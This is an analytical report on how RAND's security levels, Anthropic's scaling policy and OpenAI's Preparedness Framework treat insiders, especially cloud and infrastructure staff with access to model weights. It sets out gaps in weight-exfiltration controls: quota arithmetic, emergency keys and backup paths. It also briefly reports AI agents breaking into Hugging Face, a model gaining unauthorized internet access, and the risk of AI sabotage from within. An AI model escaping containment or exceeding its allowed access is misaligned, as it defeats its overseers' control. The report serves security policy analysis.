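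At SL3 the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed locations, and employees can't simply make another copy. The benchmark also rules out bypassing the two-person approval of security-relevant code. One such bypass is reaching the files directly instead of through the standard tools, which storage administrators can often do. That rule covers code; for the weights, RAND bars even authorized users from reading any copy directly, unless they work on an isolated network.

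The experts also said that "break glass" access, meant for emergencies or compliance, can get around most of these controls. Even in systems with several layers of encryption and access control, a few people in DevOps, the legal department or law enforcement may have this access, which can include every relevant encryption key. RAND writes that it is "particularly concerned" about such access, partly because it bypasses so many defenses at once.

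RAND's benchmarks don't rule out emergency keys until SL5, where the developer keeps no alternative way to recover a key that protects the weights, so losing the key means losing the data. At SL3 and SL4, the rule against permanent access would shorten the time emergency keys are available, if the developer applies it to emergency accounts.

### How much the output limits hold back

RAND suggests output limits at SL4 and SL5 as well as the SL3 quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts. The following figures apply these limits to a model of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), with and without the tenfold discount for compressed or partial copies.

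| Limit | Time for a full copy | Time with the tenfold discount |
|---|---|---|
| SL3, one account | 1,000 months | 100 months |
| SL3, all 50 accounts | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4, 5 percent of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5, 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months |

Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but one attacker could do the same thing by taking over their accounts or the machine that enforces the quota. The discount isn't especially cautious either. RAND notes that models work decently at 4 bits per weight, a quarter of the size of the 16-bit version, and that as little as 25 percent of a mixture-of-experts model (one made up of many specialized parts) might still be dangerous. Combining the two leaves a sixteenth of the original, about 63 gigabytes, which fifty accounts could remove in a little over five weeks.

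RAND's SL3 examples are also inconsistent. RAND suggests keeping total output from an environment where researchers run their own code under 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. But fifty accounts, each with a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, could take out 600 gigabytes a year. The two limits agree only for a 60-terabyte model. For a 1-terabyte model, the 1 percent limit would leave each of the fifty researchers about 17 megabytes a month. A developer that adopted the quota without redoing the arithmetic would have a much weaker limit than RAND's 1 percent.

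These measures apply only to people who use the interface. A storage administrator's backup doesn't pass through it, and an ordinary 10-gigabit network link can carry a terabyte in under 15 minutes. RAND acknowledges that the SL3 limit covers only some of the interfaces to the weights.

The SL4 limit applies to every continuous connection out of the protected setup, and the developer enforces it in hardware, for instance with cables that can't carry more. At 5 percent a year, the backup from a 1-terabyte model to another site would take 20 years, so the developer would have to copy the weights some other way. The storage administrator, the hypervisor administrator and the researcher all face the same limit, whatever permissions they have. (If the setup is a whole data center, the limit starts at the building's edge, and a copy from one machine to another inside it goes unhindered.)

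Such a limit would be hard to work within. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 300 words of text, shared among all of a setup's users. A popular service would need many setups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own allowance. An attacker inside twenty of them could collect a different part of the model from each and have all of it within a year. RAND calls for more research on where to set the threshold.

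At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the completely isolated network, including on drives and paper documents that someone carries out. All fifty SL3 accounts together have the same allowance. But at SL5 removals should be rare, several people must stringently review and approve each one, and each storage device must hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. The 50-gigabyte cap is fixed, so it becomes stricter as models grow.

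### Entering the room

The rules address physical staff more than any other group, but below SL4 they mainly aim to keep strangers out. At SL3, every path from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints. Guards sweep the premises for intruders (for example, hourly) and for unauthorized devices (for example, monthly). A technician with a badge and a work order gets through both checkpoints, as intended. The device sweep is most likely to affect insiders, because it could find something one of them had left behind.

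RAND warns in its list of attacks that maintenance and cleaning staff can be a route to a sensitive system even if they don't work on it, because access to the room is enough. At the Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that recorded keystrokes, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

SL4 is the first level to restrict people who are allowed in. Guards and digital systems must cover every route so that neither one person nor two together can reach the protected setup without further approval. Every entry goes into both a paper logbook and a digital log. Phones, laptops and USB sticks are banned near the setup, so a technician can't bring a personal laptop to diagnose a fault.

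Under the simpler SL5 rule, nobody, including authorized staff, may interact with the system without another trusted and authorized person present. The rule applies to both hardware technicians and storage engineers, because nearly all work at SL5 takes place on site. No other measure in the benchmarks treats every role alike. RAND also calls for frequent inspections of the devices, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables.

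RAND gives failed drives less attention. It includes discarded storage among its attack examples, but the only explicit disposal rule in its benchmarks is an SL2 measure for shredding paper. Encrypting the stored weights protects a failed drive, as does NIST SP 800-171, which requires organizations to wipe or destroy storage media before disposal.

### No third-party access, on a third party's machines

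The SL3 benchmark includes the line "No third-party service has access to the weights," but it allows the developer to store the weights with a cloud provider, whose staff run the machines. It also sets conditions for suppliers whose employees could access the weights, which would be unnecessary if no supplier could.

If "access" means permission, the line makes sense: a developer may not connect an outside company's analysis tool to the weights but may rent servers to hold them. RAND lists it with the rules on who may use the approved interfaces, next to the limits on the number of people. If "access" means the ability to read the weights, SL3 is incompatible with ordinary cloud hosting. The developer can encrypt stored weights and keep the keys from the provider, but the machine must decrypt them to run the model, and confidential computing is not in the benchmarks until SL4. The permission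 reading is more plausible because only it is consistent with the cloud storage and the supplier rule in the same benchmark.

The ban and the limits on numbers of people don't cover the provider's hypervisor and storage administrators, because nobody has given them permission. Only the supplier rule applies to them, and it requires the developer to make sure that the provider's security is commensurate with its own. Taken seriously, that would require the provider to run its own insider threat program and screen its administrators every six months. RAND doesn't specify who should validate the provider or what evidence is enough, and a developer would probably have to rely on the provider's own audit reports.

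SL3 requires the developer or a high-end professional service to handle physical security, "as opposed to" the building owner. This creates another difficulty because many cloud providers own their data centers. The provider's guards were sufficient under SL2, but read literally, SL3 would require the developer to replace them or find a provider that uses an outside firm.

SL4 strengthens the ban by never allowing third parties access to the weights or to the protected setup, which includes the hardware. If anyone not on the developer's payroll counts as a third party, the ban covers a cloud provider's technician who replaces a drive in that setup. RAND suspects that the SL4 storage requirements are "not feasible with standard service from cloud providers," though a more boutique service might meet them. It also rejects any cloud solution that doesn't give the developer's hardware at least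 a separate room.

RAND does not specify who would maintain the machines in that room. The developer could send its own technicians, leaving the provider to supply little more than space, power and cooling. Or the provider could dedicate a small team to the room under the developer's rules, which seems closer to a boutique service. For the ban to hold, the developer would then have to count some of the provider's employees as its own, and this would be the first point in the scheme where a developer had to list them.

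Whether the provider's staff could remain at SL5 depends on how the developer stores the weights. The developer can keep them on the completely isolated network or in a tamperproof device that can run or fine-tune the model but never output the weights. RAND expects all production use to rely on such devices, including deployments in which a separate organization runs the model on its own premises. The host's staff could then maintain the device without being able to read its contents. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing implementation of such a device.

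### Two, four and eight independent layers

The last measure applies to the whole system. It calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each meant to hold even if the others fail. Reviewers test each layer separately, and the failure of one counts as a failure of the system's security.

RAND explains the growing number of layers mainly by software flaws that defenders don't yet know about. Attackers at SL3 have such flaws occasionally, those at SL4 have many, and those at SL5 can produce them quickly. RAND doesn't explain why the number of layers should double each time, and the benchmarks don't list what the layers should be.

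How well security layers constrain infrastructure staff depends on who runs each layer. A developer could count the operating system's file permissions and its monitoring software as two layers. But if both run inside virtual machines on the same host, the hypervisor administrator could undermine them together, and by RAND's definition they are a single layer. Applied strictly, the definition would require a developer to keep at least one layer outside each administrator's control, which would constrain these staff more than any rule that mentions them. But RAND never asks for separate administrators, and a security team focused on software flaws could easily count each product as a layer.

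The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states. Few developers are likely to have tested either view. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but added that none of this was public. If so, most developers had not yet reached the hardware output limits or the SL4 ban on third parties in the protected setup.

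RAND judges that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, later proposed a national effort to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first version of a standard for SL5 data centers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

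## What does Anthropic promise, and does it count cloud staff as insiders?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has not settled in its policy whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders. From May 2025 to February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised to protect Claude's weights against corporate spies but excluded insiders with access to the machines that process the weights, so whether it covered cloud staff depended on whether they were insiders. Anthropic then rewrote the policy and dropped both the promise and the exclusion. It still requires partners to run their own protections against insiders, under a separate report from May 2025.

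### How the policy defined its attackers

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the idea behind it as if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company introduces stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Each set of safeguards is called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model until May 2025. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3 because Anthropic's levels depend on what a model can do, not on the strength of the attacker.

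Version 2.0, from October 2024, set the shape of the security text for the next sixteen months. Anthropic replaced its lists of specific safeguards with a result that it had to demonstrate, and it clarified which attackers the ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to stop. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from March of that year, commits the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." Seven groups of attackers were in scope:

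- "internal employees"
- corporate espionage teams
- hackers with a political cause ("hacktivists")
- groups of criminal hackers
- organized cybercrime
- terrorists
- state-sponsored programs that use broad techniques without a particular target

Anthropic put two groups out of scope because it judged that a stolen model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The first was state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example by compromising an insider. The second was about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unpublished software flaws.

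To meet the standard, Anthropic had to map the threats, follow recognized security frameworks and plan audits. It also had to document how its models would meet these criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment." It expected to follow the frameworks by combining physical security, encryption, cloud security, infrastructure policy and tight limits on access to the weights. The company listed RAND's report among the guidance it would align with "where appropriate," which does not commit it to any of RAND's levels.

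### The footnote of May 2025

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised in a footnote to the words "internal employees" that it would mitigate "most insider risk," excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, narrowed the promise to "basic insider risk." It excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to "systems that process model weights." A basic insider has no access to them, permanent or temporary. A careless server administrator would therefore count as a sophisticated insider, while a skilled hacker in the finance department would not.

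| Person | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic accountant who can't get access to the systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic researcher who can request temporary access | Covered, unless working for a state | Excluded |
| Anthropic server administrator with standing access | Covered, unless working for a state | Excluded |
| Cloud provider's storage administrator | Depends on who counts as an insider | Depends on who counts as an insider |

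Infrastructure staff are the most likely to have standing access, so the new definition affected them more than anyone else at the company. A hypervisor administrator's job inherently involves such access. A storage administrator's job seems to as well, because storage systems read and copy the weights, which seems enough to count as processing, though an administrator could object that these systems don't run the model.

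Anthropic also didn't specify who the phrase "can request" covers. If any engineer at Anthropic may file a request, even one that a colleague would refuse, most of the engineering staff would be sophisticated insiders. If only approved people may file one, the group would be much smaller.

Anthropic may have controls on people it puts out of scope, but it doesn't have to show that those controls would stop them. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not make the case that it met the standard, and the list of attackers determined how hard that case was to make.

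### Why Anthropic changed it, and an objection

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its web page about the policy and explained its reasons in the changelog of version 2.2. It argued that the weapons capability behind ASL-3 is dangerous when large numbers of people use an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Anthropic concluded that the relatively small number of employees who might be able to steal a model does not significantly affect the risk.

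Anthropic also required ASL-3 security for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For that capability, it worried mainly that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which generally doesn't depend on stolen weights.

The argument about numbers holds if an employee keeps the copy or sells it to one buyer. It is weaker if he publishes it, because a single thief then gives an unguarded model to anyone who can run it. The argument would also apply to some outsiders, such as hacktivists, whom Anthropic kept in scope even though a hacktivist with a stolen copy is no more dangerous than a server administrator with one. A company might reasonably exclude insiders with standing access because they are much harder to stop, but Anthropic gave a different reason.

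Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that the change lowered the bar days before Anthropic activated the standard. Later in May, the company released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 and presented this as a precaution. But it said it could not rule out the need, and its policy required it to treat a model it couldn't clear as having crossed the threshold. The footnote's wording therefore affected what Anthropic had to show for that release.

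In Anthropic's favor, the policy allowed amendments, and the company published this one with its reasons. The timing doesn't make those reasons better or worse. Greenblatt's objection is about the if-then form, because a promise constrains a company less if the company can weaken the required safeguards shortly before the condition that triggers them is met. The changelog doesn't cover whether Anthropic could have met the older wording.

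### Insiders or corporate spies?

Anthropic offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, began a public dispute about how the policy treated these companies' staff and executives. He thought they should be classed with corporate espionage teams, which were in scope. An Anthropic employee who replied treated them as insiders. On that reading, the staff who run the machines would be sophisticated insiders, because they have standing access to the hardware, and the policy would put them out of scope.

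Each reading has some support in version 2.2. The footnote's definitions refer to "an insider" and what that person can access, without mentioning an employer. A cloud provider's hypervisor administrator also fits the ordinary meaning of "insider", a person with authorized access.

On the other hand, the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees," and people at Amazon are not internal to Anthropic. In the changelog, Anthropic likewise justifies the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams without an exception for its suppliers. Its activation report lists attacks on cloud providers as supply chain attacks, separately from insiders, though that entry seems to mean outsiders who break into a provider.

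The spy reading fits executives better than technicians. An executive who ordered staff to copy a competitor's weights would be committing corporate espionage, because he would be acting for his company. He would be an insider only if Anthropic and its supplier were treated as a single organization. A storage administrator who copied the weights to sell them himself is harder to place, because he is neither an Anthropic employee nor part of a corporate team. He might count as a criminal, but the list mentions only criminal groups. Anthropic could have accepted Habryka's point about the executives and still left out the administrator.

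The clause on third-party environments required Anthropic to document how its models would meet all the criteria on a partner's machines, including the one on corporate espionage. On Habryka's reading, that meant protecting the weights on Amazon's servers from Amazon. On the employee's reading, the partner's environment had to resist everyone except the people who run it. A company that controls the hypervisor, the firmware and the building can defeat most protections that a customer installs on top. Confidential computing is the main technical defense against such a company, and RAND puts it at SL4.

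The two sides also disagreed about how many people the question affects, with one estimating 2,000 to 3,000 and the other 50 to 100. The difference matters because Anthropic's argument rests on a "relatively small number" of potential thieves. Fifty more people might not change that argument much, but if the higher estimate is right, counting cloud staff as insiders would exclude a far larger group than Anthropic seems to have had in mind when it wrote about employees.

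One critic of the insider reading reported discussing it with roughly 5 to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and concluded that it was idiosyncratic. This is weak evidence because the sample was informal and the critic chose the people. The text fits Habryka's view on executives better, but it is unclear about staff who act alone.

Anthropic's rule was that where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, and aim to clarify the text in the next update. That update, version 3.0 in February 2026, dropped the disputed wording.

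### The controls of May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the company's security measures. Anthropic counts more than 100 new controls and highlights four of them:

- **Two-party approval.** An employee who needs access to the weights uses a physical security key, gives a reason and gets authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.
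- **Outbound bandwidth limits.** Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, so that a large transfer stands out and security systems can block it.
- **Approved software only.** Employees' devices block programs that are not on an approved list.
- **Review of code changes.** Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically. Claude assists with the review of routine ones.

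Two-party approval applies to the people the footnote excluded, those who can request access, so Anthropic controls them without having to show that the control is enough. In October 2024, the company had said it wanted to remove permanent, high-privilege access to the weights. People with standing access would then have to request it each time, which is safer, but version 2.2 counted both people with standing access and people who can request it as sophisticated insiders.

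Like RAND's caps on access, the approval system doesn't cover a storage administrator's nightly job, which runs without a request. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. The bypasses could include the emergency access that worried RAND, but Anthropic doesn't describe them.

The bandwidth limits could restrict infrastructure staff too, because a backup to another site leaves the environment like any other traffic. Anthropic called the limits preliminary in 2025 and published no rate, so outsiders can't do the calculations that RAND's limits allow. It said it wanted a rate low enough that a thief would have great difficulty removing the weights before someone noticed. It also thought it might eventually need to keep the weights on completely isolated networks. If the limit runs on a cloud provider's equipment, the provider's network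 engineers may be able to change it.

Many of the other measures concern offices and laptops. The physical attacks Anthropic considered are break-ins at "office locations" and the coercion of employees. Its physical controls are layered office security, monitoring and guest management, which don't obviously apply to a data center. The list of approved vendors in its October 2024 plans is for employees' own devices, not for servers. The procedures for securely destroying media do cover data center hardware, since a technician who replaces a failed drive would have to follow them.

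In October 2024, Anthropic published somewhat more detailed plans, which it called non-binding. All new production infrastructure would be defined in code before it went live, giving reviewers a written record of each setting, and the security team would review infrastructure changes. The company would also plant fake model weights as decoys and search its premises for surveillance devices. The activation report confirms the review of infrastructure changes and the use of decoys in general terms.

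Cloud staff appear in a table at the end of the report. Anthropic writes that third-party partners "must implement equivalent security controls," including multi-party code review, role-based access, audit logging, insider threat protections and approval of access to model deployments. This is Anthropic's most direct published statement about the people who run its partners' machines. The requirement would oblige Amazon, Google or Microsoft to guard against their own storage administrators. It would not protect against an executive at one of these companies who decided to take the weights, because the company runs the protections. The report also doesn't explain how Anthropic checks that a partner's controls are equivalent.

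Anthropic promised in its announcement of ASL-3 to keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats." It evidently saw the exclusion as a limit on what it had to prove at ASL-3, and expected to do more over time about the people it had excluded.

### What the 2026 rewrite removed and added

The rewrite of February 24, 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic said it made the change because tests had turned out too ambiguous to show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and it might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone. On the last point, it cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible."

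Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. It contains no list of attackers in or out of scope, no definition of an insider and no clause on third-party environments. None of the changes Anthropic records for versions 3.1 to 3.4 address these points. Anthropic says in an appendix that it found lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid" and prefers to focus on the argument a developer should be able to make. The employee in the dispute with Habryka had similarly concluded that so much specific detail was unlikely to be a good idea.

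| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed for novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider range of uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
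| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Research projects on unprecedented security, and central logs that AI checks for suspicious behavior | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

The first row leaves the status of cloud staff largely unclear. Anthropic promises that its measures will stay at least as robust as the ASL-3 protections of 2025, although "specifics may change." This keeps the requirement on partners, but the company no longer promises to show that any particular group of attackers would fail. Habryka's argument depended on the earlier promise to stop corporate espionage teams, which Anthropic has dropped.

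The gap between the last two columns is widest for novel weapons. RAND's SL4 never allows third parties access to the weights or to the protected hardware, while ASL-3 protections allow partners to run Claude on their own machines. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, but it has made a narrower promise for the last row. If it develops such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development or deployment as needed until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

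For that row, Anthropic also recommends that developers account for "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access." It says the controls should restrict employees and contractors, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, and should account for unauthorized changes to a model. RAND's two reports leave most of this out because they deal with theft. In May 2025 Anthropic's standard did not cover people with high access, and a year later the company advised the industry to plan for them. That advice applies to far more capable models, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it on its own.

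It is as unclear as it was in 2025 whether "other insiders" include a cloud provider's staff. Anthropic also recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights." If Google, Amazon and Microsoft joined one, Anthropic could leave corporate espionage by them out of its planning and still follow its own recommendations. Until then, the quoted sentence suggests that a cloud provider with its own AI models could be a threat.

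### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Since version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic has had to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that are not hard commitments but on which it publicly grades itself. One goal is to keep comprehensive, central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)." This could catch a nightly backup that goes to the wrong place, if the records include storage logs. Anthropic would need a cloud provider's cooperation to get any logs the provider holds. Another goal was to launch research projects on "unprecedented levels of information security," and Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched them and set more detailed goals for them.

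The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must describe the security measures in place for the models the report covers, discuss how effective they are and note any noteworthy changes since the previous report. Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons such as public safety or contracts with third parties, and either reason could apply to details of how a cloud partner limits its own staff.

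Outsiders have examined parts of Anthropic's security. Auditors reviewed its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. It also holds audited attestations or certifications for SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, and it hires outside testers to attack its systems. Anthropic reports these reviews itself, and its summary doesn't show whether any auditor considered a cloud provider's administrators.

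The policy includes two other kinds of review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, not whether the safeguards work. External reviewers must also comment publicly on a Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can request such a review at other times and must approve the reviewers. In February 2026, none of Anthropic's models required these external reviews, though the company was running pilots.

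Anthropic requires the reviewers to have experience testing models for dangerous capabilities. It doesn't require expertise in data center security, which they would need to judge whether the partners' controls are equivalent.

### Grades for each layer

Version 2.2 put Anthropic's own staff with standing access out of scope, so it is rated Excluded for them at every layer. For a cloud provider's staff, Habryka's reading and the Anthropic employee's reading are both arguable, so version 2.2 is rated Silent under the rule for ambiguous wording.

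Taken alone, version 3.4 gets a grade of Silent on every layer. For example, its plan to collect logs would not change how a storage administrator does the nightly backup. But Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its 2025 protections, so the activation report's grades are the ones that count. The first six rows apply to Anthropic's own employees.

| Layer | Grade | Wording that earns it |
|---|---|---|
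| Hypervisor | Implied | "Security review of infrastructure changes" |
| Firmware | Implied | The same phrase, applied to updates |
| Remote console | Implied | The same phrase, applied to start-up settings |
| Storage | Named | "Restricted storage locations" |
| Network | Named | Network segmentation and outbound bandwidth limits |
| Physical machines | Implied | "Secure destruction of media" |
| Cloud provider's staff, physical machines | Implied | Partners "must implement equivalent security controls" |
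| Cloud provider's staff, all other layers | Implied | The same requirement, including audit logging and insider threat protections |

The grades for hypervisors, firmware and remote consoles are generous. Anthropic lists its review of infrastructure changes under cloud security, but cloud customers can't normally change a server's firmware or management controller. The review would matter at those layers only where Anthropic's own staff run the hardware. On rented machines, the security of everything below the operating system depends on the requirement that partners have equivalent controls.

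## What does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ask of the layers below the application?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to controlling changes to its infrastructure and securing its data centers once a model reaches the High level of capability. The framework includes "internal adversaries" among the attackers but doesn't mention hypervisors, firmware, administrators or any of RAND's levels. It lists no security controls for Critical, the level above High, although OpenAI has had a Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, since September 2026. OpenAI has strengthened the lower layers since a serious incident in July 2026, mainly to keep AI models contained, with much less attention to the staff who run those layers.

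### The version in force

OpenAI's first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from December 2023, and version 2 replaced it on April 15, 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The company paused some of its training, and on August 18 it promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already under way. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported a second pause from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

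The rewrite does not seem to have appeared by mid-November 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2. The company was still using version 2's levels on November 5, when it released a hacking model that it rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Version 2 is therefore the one to compare with RAND's levels and Anthropic's policy.

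The August post suggests that a new version would combine monitoring, alignment work and security measures. OpenAI describes the security measures as limits on "what AI systems can access or affect," so such a version could leave the rules for staff unchanged.

### What OpenAI requires at High

OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of a new route. All three categories require the same security controls at High, and OpenAI must apply them during development, before any release. These controls are the only safeguard the framework lists for AI research at High. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High in that category.

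The controls most relevant to infrastructure staff are these:

- Staff receive access according to their job and their need to know, and access to models "must be strictly limited."
- "Changes to critical infrastructure should undergo multi-person approval and review."
- Defenses overlap, and they include "physical and datacenter security," network segmentation, workload isolation and data encryption.
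- OpenAI buys hardware and software from reputable sources and carries out "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers."
- On-call staff watch security logs around the clock, and outside auditors regularly check the controls.

The framework's rule on changes reaches furthest below the application. OpenAI must authorize, document, test and approve every modification to its systems, applications and infrastructure. That would include a firmware update, a change to a hypervisor setting, or a change an engineer makes to a start-up setting through a management controller. Several people must approve changes to "critical infrastructure," but OpenAI doesn't define the phrase, so a team could treat the training cluster as critical and leave out the management network that controls its servers.

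The rule fits less well when an action modifies nothing. A hypervisor administrator who takes a snapshot of a running machine leaves it unchanged, as does a storage administrator whose nightly job copies a volume. The need-to-know rule covers the storage administrator better, because someone would have to justify his access to the volume.

In its only sentence describing the attackers, OpenAI says its practices "are designed to protect against external and internal adversaries." This is broader than Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which excluded staff with standing access. OpenAI's wording covers a server administrator who turns against the company, however much access they have. But OpenAI doesn't specify how capable an insider its controls should stop. Anthropic had to make the case that it could stop most of the attackers in scope, and RAND ties each security level to attackers with a stated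 budget and number of people.

The same passage mentions ISO 27001, SOC 2, FedRAMP and NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls for US federal systems. The NIST catalog covers firmware integrity and remote maintenance, but OpenAI promises only to align with frameworks "such as" these and does not select a set of controls from any of them.

It is also a little unclear how binding the list is. The controls are in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards, which OpenAI warns is not definitive. But in the security part of that appendix, OpenAI writes, "We will require the following practices for High capability models." That sentence is more specific than the warning, so the better reading is that the practices are mandatory and the details can vary.

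OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI counts security controls as safeguards, so the approval rule for infrastructure may be one of the requirements it can relax.

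### A second framework mentions insiders

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and it treats the two documents as a joint account of its practices. The new document's security chapter is short but more specific about model weights than the Preparedness Framework.

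OpenAI writes there that it encrypts weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously and controls access through measures such as multi-party approval and detailed logging. It doesn't say who holds the encryption keys, so it's unclear whether a storage administrator could use the copy in a backup. The passage is about "unreleased" weights, which probably means weights that the company has not published for anyone to download. If it meant models OpenAI has not yet launched, the protection would end when a model became available to customers, which makes little sense for a measure against theft.

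The framework has a separate entry for insiders. "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened and subject to regular training," and OpenAI monitors internally for unusual activity. OpenAI's own hypervisor and storage administrators clearly count as personnel. A cloud provider's administrators probably don't, because OpenAI would then have to screen and train another company's workforce. A self-employed technician whom OpenAI hires to replace drives would count, but one who does the same work for the building's owner probably wouldn't.

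The chapter has one sentence on the buildings that house the hardware: "Physical security of hosting infrastructure is protected by access controls and inspections." It applies equally well to rented buildings and ones OpenAI owns, but it doesn't cover who inspects, how often, or whether anyone checks the people allowed in.

### A Critical model without a Critical standard

If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework again before reaching that level. It wrote that its approach would need to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of version 2, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

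Astra reached the level before any update appeared. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra had them. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

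Whether OpenAI followed its own rule in between is debatable. By August 18 it required its strictest security safeguards for work on Astra and had left many jobs paused until they complied, but some training and evaluation continued. On August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, after setting new safety and security requirements. OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the specified standard, since the framework doesn't oblige it to publish one. Critics could reply that outsiders can't judge whether a halt should have ended if they can't read the standard. Both positions fit the text, but the missing update makes OpenAI's harder to check.

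OpenAI's published material on Astra's safeguards addresses two dangers, which *Path to Astra* describes as malicious actors using the model and the model taking unauthorized actions by itself. *Path to Astra* does not cover theft of the weights or insiders. Most of the protection against malicious users comes from the service around the model or from the model's training. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who copied the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

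Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation among the restrictions on Astra. Encrypting checkpoints protects more stored copies than encrypting only the finished model would.

### Controls built to contain models

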